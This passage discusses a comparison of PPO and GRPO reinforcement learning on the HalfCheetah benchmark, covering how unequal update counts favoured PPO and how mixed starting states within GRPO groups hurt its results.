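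These results agree with the finding that critics help most with small batches and long tasks, since each GRPO update used only eight episodes by default. But the comparison also favoured PPO by updating it more often. PPO updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while GRPO updated only after whole episodes. With HalfCheetah's usual 1,000-step episodes and a budget of a million steps, PPO had about 980 rounds of updates and GRPO had 125.

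The groups also mixed episodes with different starting states, so a low score could reflect a hard start instead of bad actions. This mixing may be why groups of 8 generally did better than groups of up to 64. When Wei and colleagues gave every episode in a group the same start, GRPO matched or beat PPO on HalfCheetah in some settings, though with 200 actions it only equalled the version that bootstrapped most.
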